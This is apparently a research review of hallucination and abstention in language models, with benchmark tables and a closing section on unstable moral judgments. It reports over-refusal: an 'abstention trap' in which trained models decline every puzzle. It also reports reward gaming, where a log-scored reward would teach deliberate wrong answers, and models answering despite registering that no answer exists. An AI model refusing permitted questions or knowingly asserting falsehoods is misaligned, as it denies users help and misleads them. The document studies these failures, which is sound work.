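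In OpenAI's 2025 comparison on SimpleQA, the penalty for wrong answers determines which of two models ranks higher. With no penalty, o4-mini scores 24 points per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22. With a penalty of 1 point per error, o4-mini's 75 errors lower its score to −51, while gpt-5-thinking-mini's 26 errors lower its score to −4. Any penalty above about 0.04 puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. However, its score of −4 is still below the zero a model would get by declining every question.

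Telling models the penalty for a wrong answer only partly changes their behaviour. In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues added scoring rules to the SimpleQA questions they gave GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough, and all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

The same experiment shows that scoring only by accuracy can lead developers to reject a useful technique. The consistency check described earlier lowered every model's accuracy, but it raised every model's score under a stated penalty of 1. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 0.46 to 0.55.

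Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models responded less to stated penalties. They gave 11 leading models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with penalties for wrong answers as high as 100, at which a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident. The models typically declined fewer than 1% of the questions, although more than 10% of their answers were wrong. The difference from the *Nature* result may come from the tasks, since SimpleQA consists of questions about obscure facts. In both experiments, instructions alone did not make the models cautious enough.

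### Reasoning training that weakens abstention

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. If the scoring argument is right, training them with a 1-or-0 reward should make them less likely to decline to answer.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasises. Sometimes a model expressed doubt in its written reasoning but not in its final answer. Allowing more reasoning raised accuracy and generally reduced abstention further. Size made almost no difference to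 abstention among Llama models of 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

Both of those reasoning models learned mainly by imitating written examples of reasoning, so their results don't isolate the effect of the reward. The Tülu 3 models allow a more direct test, because their developers released a version after each stage of post-training. Kirichenko and her co-authors found that the final stage, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, made abstention worse.

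In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 8% of a set of unanswerable word problems, down from 30%. The other models' refusal rates also fell.

They then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The same Qwen model now declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its average accuracy on five sets of answerable problems was about 50%, compared with 53% after the standard training. The smallest model hardly learned to decline when 10% of the problems were unanswerable, but at 30% it declined about 90% of unanswerable questions with no clear loss of accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct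 did worse with large shares of unanswerable problems, and at 50% its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 36% to 25%.

The weaker abstention therefore came from what the training rewarded, and a modest change to the data largely reversed it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) is consistent with this explanation. It concludes that reasoning models often register internally that a problem has no solution but answer it anyway.

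Newer reasoning models don't all have this weakness. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that even the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined more questions than the non-reasoning models GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. Both models in OpenAI's 2025 comparison reason before answering, yet one declined 1% of the questions and the other 52%. Among the four models in the *Nature* experiment, Gemini 3 Pro declined about 1% of SimpleQA questions without special instructions, Grok 4 about 4%, GPT-5 about 7% and Claude Opus 4.5 about 33%. Reasoning models can therefore decline often, though several leading models of late 2025 rarely did. SimpleQA questions all have answers, so these figures don't show whether the same models notice when a question omits information they need, such as the dog's weight.

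### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can also keep the model answering every question and reward it for stating its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have a model give a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with each answer. The reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward works out as

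*p*² − (*p* − *q*)².

The model does best by stating its true chance of success, because *q* = *p* makes the second term zero. The remaining term, *p*², is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the scoring also rewards giving the best answer.

Not every measure of calibration has this property. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared one, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0, so the model would learn to give wrong answers on purpose.

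Damani and co-authors trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several passages, and removed some of the relevant passages to create uncertainty. Accuracy was 62.1% with the new reward and 63.0% with an ordinary 1-or-0 reward. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points with the new reward and 37 with the ordinary one. AUROC, the measure of discrimination, was 0.69 with the new reward and 0.50, the level of chance, with the ordinary one.

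The number of wrong answers barely changed, so this method makes errors easier to recognise rather than rarer. Ordinary training had not erased the information needed to recognise errors, because the probabilities that the ordinarily trained model gave to its answers still had an AUROC of 0.72, even though its stated confidence was useless. Asking that model to reason about its uncertainty reduced the gap only from 37 points to 34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

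### Rewarding "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a model 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The training method samples several responses to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Declining scores above average when the other responses are wrong, so it becomes more common, and below average when they are right, so it becomes rarer. With a right-or-wrong reward, declining and answering wrongly score the same, so training doesn't favor declining.

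The researchers tested two models on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. These are the average results per 100 questions:

| Model | Right / wrong before training | Right / wrong with right-or-wrong reward | Right / wrong with three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no documents | 32 / 53 | 37 / 63 | 31 / 21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, documents | 38 / 54 | 52 / 48 | 44 / 19 |
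| Qwen2.5 7B, no documents | 23 / 61 | 29 / 71 | 19 / 13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, documents | 39 / 47 | 48 / 50 | 38 / 15 |

These results support the training claim as it applies to post-training. For Llama without documents, the choice of reward alone accounted for the difference between 63 errors and 21. But the right-or-wrong reward can't be the only cause of the errors, because Llama already gave 53 wrong answers before this training began. With documents, the right-or-wrong reward reduced Llama's errors slightly, because the model learned to find more of the answers.

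Wei and colleagues also compared their reward with a simpler approach. They sampled 256 answers to each training question, changed the question's label to "I don't know" if none was right, and trained the model to imitate the labels. Without documents, Qwen trained this way gave 11 wrong answers and 10 right ones. With the three-way reward, it gave about as many wrong answers but nearly twice as many right ones, so the number of right answers lost depends heavily on the method.

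Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty for a wrong answer instead of fixing it at 1. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on difficult competition problems from a dataset called MATH and got these results per 100 problems:

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | About 0 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 |

The penalty of 1 removed about five errors and lost one right answer. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 removed fewer than four more errors and lost about 25 right answers, as expected if the model separates right answers from wrong ones imperfectly. The loss may still be worth it where mistakes are serious. If each error loses 10 points, the model trained with a penalty of 10 scores about 35, the one trained with a penalty of 1 scores 25, and the one trained without a penalty scores −25.

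### When a model learns to decline too much

Too large a penalty can stop a model from answering at all. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Penalties from 1 to 5 cut wrong answers from about 15% to below 2%, and the model declined far more hard puzzles than easy ones. With a penalty of 10, it declined 97% of the easy puzzles early in training but only about 10% later, while it kept declining more than 95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it ended up declining every puzzle.

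*KARL* (2026) traces a similar problem to the fixed three-way reward. Early in training, many groups of sampled responses contain only wrong answers and refusals, so refusing earns the highest reward. The model may then refuse so often that it stops improving or even becomes less accurate. The paper calls this an "abstention trap".

Several methods from 2026 adjust the reward to avoid this. For models that use search tools, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets the reward for declining at 1 − *p*, where *p* is the model's estimated chance of answering that question correctly. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so answering has the higher expected reward when *p* is above 50%. The method also adjusts the reward for declining if the model declines too often or too rarely. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate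 rewards for declining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

*TIAR* (2026) describes a method by Wu and colleagues that lets the user set the confidence threshold through a risk score *t*. Declining to answer earns 2*t* − 1. If right and wrong answers earn 1 and −1, answering has the higher expected score only when confidence is above *t*, as in Kalai and colleagues' proposal. Training one model to follow every threshold can be difficult, however. When Mohamadi and his co-authors trained a single model with the penalty stated in each question, it became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose and did not match separate models trained for each penalty.

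### Whether the missing answers are really lost

Whether rewarding caution reduced right answers in the *TruthRL* table depends on the comparison. After training with the three-way reward, Llama with documents gave nearly 7 more right answers and 35 fewer errors per 100 questions than before training. But it gave about 8 fewer right answers than the same model trained on a right-or-wrong reward. The second comparison is fairer because it separates the effect of rewarding caution from the benefit of extra training. By that measure, the three-way reward reduced right answers by 6 to 10 per 100 questions and errors by 29 to 58.

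However, a model that declines a question by default may still be able to answer it. In the *Nature* experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 gave 37 right answers per 100 questions by default and 46 when instructed to make its best guess. The other three models, which rarely declined anyway, gained at most one per 100. OpenAI's cautious small model also became more accurate than o4-mini once the questions included how answers would be scored, which suggests that it too had been declining some questions it could answer.

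A second model can also take over the questions that the first one declines. Mohamadi and colleagues passed each MATH problem through a series of models, starting with the one trained with the highest penalty and moving to a less cautious one after each refusal. The series reached 90.0% accuracy with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem, compared with 88.6% for the model trained without a penalty. But the last model in the series almost always answers, so most of the errors return. The series is more useful if it ends with a human expert instead.

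The experiments therefore contradict the strong claim that every reduction in error requires a comparable loss of ability. They don't show that the loss can reach zero, and they used models with at most 8 billion parameters.

### Whether caution carries over to new topics

Damani and colleagues tested their models on kinds of questions that were absent from the training, including trivia, common sense and graduate-level science. The table gives the averages:

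| Training data and reward | Accuracy on other topics | Gap between confidence and accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, ordinary | 53.9% | 46 points | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, calibrated | 56.2% | 21 points | 0.68 |
| Mathematics, ordinary | 52.5% | 49 points | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, calibrated | 50.9% | 25 points | 0.60 |
| Mathematics, calibrated, after a warm-up | 43.8% | 18 points | 0.66 |

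The new reward roughly halved the gap on unfamiliar topics, with little change in accuracy. The remaining gap of more than 20 points is still large compared with 3 points on HotpotQA itself. The warm-up, in which the model first imitated written discussions of uncertainty, improved its calibration further but made it less accurate on other topics than it had been before any training (47.8%). The researchers suspect that the warm-up made the model forget some of what it had learned. This loss of capability came from the warm-up, not from the reward for calibration.

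Caution learned on one test can also carry over to a similar one. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on one set of medical exam questions and found the same trade-off between errors and refusals on a second set not used in training. Both sets cover medicine, so the transfer is narrow.

Shi and colleagues report a much larger effect. After training only on mathematics, with 10% of the problems unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, compared with 9% after the standard training. But they measured accuracy on answerable questions only in mathematics, and a model that had learned to decline nearly every factual question would also get 99%. The result therefore shows that the habit of declining carried over to factual questions, but not that the model could distinguish the ones it should answer.

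## What test results of leading models show about knowledge and error

The experiments on rewarding caution used small models. Companies keep most details of their leading models' training private, so the best evidence about those models comes from tests of the finished products. The AA-Omniscience test is especially useful because it counts wrong answers and refusals separately and covers dozens of models. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched it in November 2025.

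### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions written by a program built on GPT-5. The program takes facts from authoritative sources, turns them into questions with one short answer, and rewrites or discards any that are unclear. For example, one draft asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, and the program made it answerable by adding that the Privy Council decided the case in 2020. The program also removes questions that are too similar to others or too easy for leading models. The remaining questions cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. Because they are deliberately hard, error rates on them are probably much higher than in everyday use.

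Models answer from memory, without search or other tools. They are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another language model then marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the right answer is 24.8, for example, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A response that admits ignorance and then names some likely candidates counts as not attempted, so the responses marked incorrect are mostly false statements presented as fact.

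Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the shares of all questions with correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. The three measures are

accuracy = *c*

hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*) = *i*/(1 − *c*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*).

The hallucination rate excludes questions the model answered correctly, so it differs from the error rate, *i*. The net score deducts one point for each error, so answering is worthwhile only when a model is more than 50% confident, though the models' instructions don't include this threshold. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models tested at launch.

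In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains that the new version leaves out questions that no longer separated the leading models. Most models score lower on it even though they haven't become worse, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. Models don't seem to have gained much from training on the published questions, since net scores on the published and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

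### Scores as shares of all questions

The published figures are easier to compare as shares of all questions. On version 1.1, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon an accuracy of 58% and a hallucination rate of 11%. The model therefore did not answer 42 of every 100 questions correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 11% of those 42, or about 5. Gemini 4 Argon, an earlier Google model, had an accuracy of 48% and a hallucination rate of 4%, so it gave wrong answers to about 2 of every 100 questions (4% of 52).

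Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference, 12, is its number of wrong answers per 100 questions. It did not answer 21 of every 100 questions correctly, so its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%.

For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the published figures are a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%. Measured per 100 questions, these give two equations:

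*c* − *i* = 48 and *i* = 0.5 × (100 − *c*).

Substituting the second into the first gives 1.5*c* = 98, so *c* is about 65 and *i* about 17.

| Model (reasoning setting) | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 48 |
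| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |

Fable gives fewer wrong answers than Opus but has a higher hallucination rate, because the rate is the share of missed questions that a model answers wrongly, and Fable misses far fewer questions. Opus answers 17 of its 35 missed questions wrongly, while Fable answers 12 of its 21 wrongly. A model that answered 99 questions correctly and one wrongly would have a hallucination rate of 100%. Artificial Analysis rounds its figures, so Fable's true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%, but even 51% is above the rate for Opus.

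The hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the right answer, and it is slightly higher for Fable than for Opus. Someone who relies on the answers may care more about the share that are wrong. Leaving aside partly correct answers, that share is about 4% for Argon, 7% for Carbon, 13% for Fable and 21% for Opus.

The best choice also depends on how much harm an error does. If each error lost a model 3 points instead of 1, the same answers would give Carbon about 44 points, Fable 43, Argon 42 and Opus 13. With a 9-point penalty, Argon would lead with about 29, followed by Carbon with 16, Fable with −29 and Opus with −91.

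### Models that improved on both counts

A difference in confidence threshold can't explain why one model gets more questions right and fewer wrong than another. The better model must be on a higher error–accuracy curve. Fable and Opus differ in this way, by about 14 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions.

OpenAI's models changed in the same direction on the original version of the test. At launch, GPT-5 had 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate, or about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports 63% accuracy and a 51% hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra, or about 19 wrong answers. The two results come from different graders because Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to GPT-5.6 Luna in August. But it reported that changing graders on several tests moved most models' overall scores by less than a point, so the switch is unlikely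 to explain a drop of 30 wrong answers per 100 questions.

GPT-6 Astra evidently supplies more facts than GPT-5. Its hallucination rate also fell, so it guesses less often when it lacks the answer. These results contradict the strong claim that developers can't reduce errors without also losing right answers. They don't show whether an even more cautious GPT-6 Astra would keep most of its right answers.

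General capability and hallucination do not rise together across models. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models knew more facts but did not consistently hallucinate less. Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, had a better net score than several newer models with greater general ability. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) attributes Llama's lead over larger versions of Kimi K2 to its 51% hallucination rate, one of the lowest at the time. Very small models can also have low rates. LFM3-1.7B can store relatively few facts, but it has the third-lowest rate listed on version 1.1 of the benchmark, at 8%.

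### Google's models and the price of caution

Google's models became more cautious but answered fewer questions correctly. On the original version of the test, Gemini 4 Argon, released in September 2026, answered 50% of the questions correctly, 5 percentage points fewer than its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its hallucination rate was 15%, which means 7 or 8 wrong answers per 100 questions. Argon scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and office work, up from 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis attributes the gain partly to less hallucination.

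The two models could lie on the same error–accuracy curve, since raising the confidence threshold for answering would alone reduce the number of both wrong and right answers. But the change could also result from better confidence estimates together with knowledge of fewer facts.

General ability did not decline along with the number of right answers. On Terminal-Bench 4, which tests complex work on a computer's command line, Google's score rose from 4% to 57%. The Intelligence Index includes results from AA-Omniscience, so a lower hallucination rate raises it directly. But the hallucination rate counts for only 5% of the current version of the index, so a fall from 100% to 15% would add only about 4 points. The September comparison used an earlier version, but a 23-point rise in the index must reflect much more than caution.

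Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on the index at that time. On AA-Omniscience, Argon gave 13 fewer right answers per 100 questions than GPT-6 Astra and about 11 fewer wrong ones. Two models of similar general ability can therefore differ greatly in how often they give wrong answers, although here the model with fewer errors also gave fewer right answers.

Argon's results also show why scores from the two versions shouldn't be combined. Removing questions that a model gets right lowers its accuracy but leaves its hallucination rate unchanged, because that rate depends only on the questions it misses. GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed, from 51% to 50%, but Argon's fell from 15% to 4%, so something else must have changed, perhaps the other questions, the grading or the model itself.

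### What a single score leaves open

Comparing different models can't isolate the effect of caution, because they also differ in size, training data and post-training. Argon may have scored 5 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro on accuracy because Google trained it to decline more questions, or because it stored fewer facts.

To find out whether a model lacks an answer or only declines to give it, Artificial Analysis would have to test each model twice, once with an instruction to answer every question and once with permission to decline. AA-Omniscience includes only the second condition. Results under the two conditions can differ widely, as they did for Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. If Argon behaves similarly, it may be able to give some of the answers it seems to lack.

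A rough calculation shows why this missing measurement matters. Suppose Fable raised its confidence threshold until its wrong answers fell from 12 to 2, the same number as Argon's. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, Fable would keep about 55 right answers at an AUROC of 0.85 but only about 35 at 0.71, compared with Argon's 48. Fable would therefore need an AUROC of about 0.8 or more on the answers it now gives to match Argon's error rate and still give at least as many right answers.

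A model's tendency to guess also depends partly on its reasoning setting. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 4% with medium reasoning and 11% with high reasoning. Comparisons between one company's "high" setting and another's "max" are therefore inexact.

### Long conversations with citations

Writing a long answer in which every detail is right is harder than declining a short question. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder task with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The tested models had to cite sources for their factual claims.

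For questions outside programming, a judging program extracts individual claims from each answer, searches for the cited sources and reads their full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, when its designers had required answers that don't change over time. For programming questions, the judge looks for invented software packages, functions and options, and measures the share of answers that contain at least one.

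This definition is broader than "a false statement presented as fact", because a true claim with the wrong citation also counts. The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims, it agreed with two human annotators 97% of the time about whether the source was right. It agreed with them 88% of the time about whether the source supported the claim, compared with 92.5% agreement between the annotators themselves. The judge is therefore useful for comparing models but less reliable on any single claim.

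Without web search, every model had a high hallucination rate. The average across the four subjects was 53.8% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning, 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 61.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. Within each company's range, more capable models usually hallucinated less. The rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5 nano to 75.9% for GPT-5 mini and 71.8% for GPT-5, all without extended reasoning. Among Anthropic's models, it fell from 79.5% for Haiku 4.5 to 65.6% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60.0% for Opus 4.5. If capability itself produced hallucination, the rates should have risen with capability.

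More reasoning had mixed effects. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 28.8% with a little, then rose to 33.5% at the medium setting and fell to 25.7% at the highest. Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% to 46% at every setting. Fan and colleagues suggest that stronger reasoning leads models to write longer, more detailed answers, which contain more claims that could be wrong.

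Later in the conversation, models repeated between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from their first answers. Hallucination rates generally rose across turns in the subjects that required citations but fell in programming, probably because the follow-up questions there narrowed a broad task to one function or one bug.

### Whether the same models do well on both tests

Fan and colleagues tested models that preceded Gemini 4 and Fable 5.2, so a direct comparison has to use older ones. Three models with published hallucination rates on both tests appear in opposite order:

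| Model | AA-Omniscience, original version | HalluHard, no search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 81% | 64.8% |

The percentages measure different things, so only the order matters, and Sonnet and GPT-5 are nearly equal on HalluHard. Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model when AA-Omniscience launched because it declined most of the questions it couldn't answer. It got only 16% right, compared with GPT-5's 39%. HalluHard requires a detailed answer with citations and scores only the claims a model makes, so a model with little knowledge does badly unless it also limits its claims to those it can support. Haiku evidently didn't do this in its long answers, even though it declined so many short questions.

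Fan and colleagues found that the form of the question affects how often models decline to answer. In a separate experiment, they asked 350 short questions, some about obscure artworks and papers and others about invented ones. Models declined far more often than in the long conversations. They usually recognised the invented items but tended to guess about the obscure real ones. This fits the earlier evidence that a familiar name can make a model less likely to decline. GPT-5.2 declined more often with reasoning than without it, especially on obscure items, whereas DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend.

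### How much web search helps

With web search, models can answer nearly all short factual questions that have published answers. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search, which is close to the maximum because about 3% of the test's questions may be faulty. In the *Nature* experiment, GPT-5 got only 49% right without search.

Search helps less with the long answers in HalluHard, and the benefit varies by subject:

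| Subject | Opus 4.5 without search | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 without search | GPT-5.2 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Both GPT-5.2 columns are for the version with reasoning. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus without search and worse with it, so the ranking depends on the tools as well as the model. Search halved Opus's average rate, but slightly raised its rate in programming and GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases.

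On research questions, search mainly helped the models avoid citing the wrong source or one that didn't exist. These failures fell from 38.6% of claims to 7.0% for Claude Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Claims that the cited source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Part of this gap may be because Claude cited more encyclopedias, while GPT more often cited research papers, many of them PDFs that the models couldn't open from the links they retrieved.

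Missing facts in the training data can't fully explain the remaining errors, because the model often has a relevant source and still describes it wrongly. Fan and colleagues think developers can reduce this kind of error by giving models more time to check their claims and better access to full documents. They expect obscure facts to remain harder, because new ones keep appearing.

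## What value instability is and how it is measured

Value instability is a change in the values a model states or acts on when nothing that should affect them has changed. Researchers test for it by repeatedly asking a model moral questions and changing something each time, but they don't all agree on which changes should affect the answers.

### Justified and unjustified change

Suppose a model bluntly tells a programmer that a function is badly written and needs replacing, then talks gently to a user whose father has just died. Its tone changes, but the same concern for what each person needs explains both replies. Using one tone for both would be more uniform but less considerate.

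A case from Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, is different. The researchers gave models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing, asked which act was morally worse, and worked out a ranking from the answers. They then swapped which description came first in each pair. For one set of descriptions, Grok produced these rankings:

| Order within each pair | Grok's ranking of violations, from worst to least bad |
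|---|---|
| Original | Physical harm, sanctity, liberty, fairness, authority, emotional harm, loyalty |
| Reversed | Emotional harm, authority, loyalty, fairness, liberty, physical harm, sanctity |

The acts were the same both times, so nothing about them could justify moving physical harm from first place to sixth. In both cases, the test is whether a morally relevant feature of the situation could justify the difference.

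Value instability comes in several kinds, depending on what differs between one answer and the next:

| Kind | What differs between the answers |
|---|---|
| Random variation | Nothing, because the model answers an identical question again |
| Sensitivity to wording | The phrasing, the order of the options or the required form of the reply |
| Dependence on setting or role | The task that the answer belongs to, or the character the model plays |
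| Drift | How long the conversation has lasted |
| Change through training | The model itself, after its developers train it further |

A change of setting or role is the hardest to judge, because a model playing a villain in a story should talk like one.

### Random variation, wording and point of view

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured several of these kinds on the same 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. For each post, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B had to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or answer that they couldn't give a verdict.

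When the researchers asked the same question three times, the models' verdicts varied on 4–13% of the posts. Small edits, such as removing one sentence or altering an irrelevant detail, changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is within the range of this random variation, so the edits themselves probably had little effect. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts.

Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited posts and found that all kept the central conflict. Some of the 24.3% may still be reasonable, because the retold versions drop the forum's usual language and neutralise the narrator's stance, and a careful reader might trust a neutral account more than a self-interested one. Even so, a person seeking advice could get a different verdict depending on how they tell the same story.

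The verdicts also depended on how the researchers asked for them. For example, some prompts requested the explanation before the verdict and others requested it afterwards. Verdicts from different structured prompts agreed only 67.6% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because it comes from a smaller sample with equal numbers of the four main verdicts, including the no-blame cases in which verdicts flip most easily.

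Verdicts changed most on posts where the model already gave inconsistent verdicts when asked the same question again. Repeating a question can therefore help detect unstable moral judgments, much as it can help detect invented facts.

An earlier study, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024), found models fairly steady when the wording changed. It used about 8,000 questions, including translations, on more than 300 topics. It compared a model's answers across paraphrases of one question, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and translations between English, Chinese, German and Japanese. Its score measures how much the model's probabilities of supporting or opposing something change. The score is 0 if they never change and about 0.46 if the model swings between complete support and complete opposition.

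Models with 34 billion or more parameters were at least as consistent as the 165 human participants. On related questions about American topics, average inconsistency was 0.29 for people, 0.19 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant and 0.12 for its base model. The assistant was very inconsistent about euthanasia (about 0.4) but not about women's rights (about 0). The base model scored about 0.2 on euthanasia and about 0.1 on women's rights. Most other base models were also more consistent than the assistants built from them.

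The comparison with people favours the models, because each person's answer counted as complete support or complete opposition. A nearly undecided person who changes their mind therefore scores as a full reversal, while a model that moves from 55% support to 45% scores as a small change. A model that always split its probability evenly would score as perfectly consistent. This could explain part of the base models' advantage. Related questions can also deserve different answers, as Moore and his co-authors acknowledge. For example, a person may oppose euthanasia morally but not want to ban it.

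### Whether a model's choices form one ranking

Instead of checking answers one by one, researchers can ask whether all of a model's choices fit together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to choose one of the two. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They then gave every outcome *x* a utility, meaning a score for how much the model favours it, with an average μₓ and a spread σₓ. The scores predict that the model will choose *x* over *y* with probability

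P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts its input into a probability using the standard bell curve. If *x* has an average of 2, *y* has an average of 1 and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time.

These scores fitted the choices of more capable models better, and those models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three options, but the largest models did so in under 1%. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

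The scores also imply some disturbing trade-offs, such as GPT-4o valuing one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison of countries with the same model but changed the reply format. GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it chose "no preference" for every pair when a five-point scale included that option.

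Both results can be true of the same model. A person who values two lives equally would pick one at random if forced to choose, whereas GPT-4o's forced choices followed a pattern. That pattern may matter if someone uses the model to make forced choices, but it doesn't show that the model would act on a preference when it is free to treat people equally.

Khan and her colleagues also gave five leading models 180 survey questions and changed only the order of the answer options, or whether the model replied with a number or in words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the typical difference between the answers of people in different countries. A researcher who used only one format could therefore mistake the format's effects for a model's cultural outlook.

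Wasson and her colleagues tested how averaging over both orders affects the results. They gave five models six sets of descriptions in two orders, which made 60 sets of choices. In 36 of them, the model's majority choices fitted a single ranking. Only 8 sets passed a stricter test, which required the model to give each choice in the ranking a probability of at least 90%.

Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the pattern of choices when they didn't form a ranking, in 26 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with three of its six sets unaffected. The test is demanding because a ranking of seven items counts as changed if just two neighbours swap places. The researchers also ran the models without reasoning and used only the probabilities of the first token of each answer, so the models could not revise their answers.

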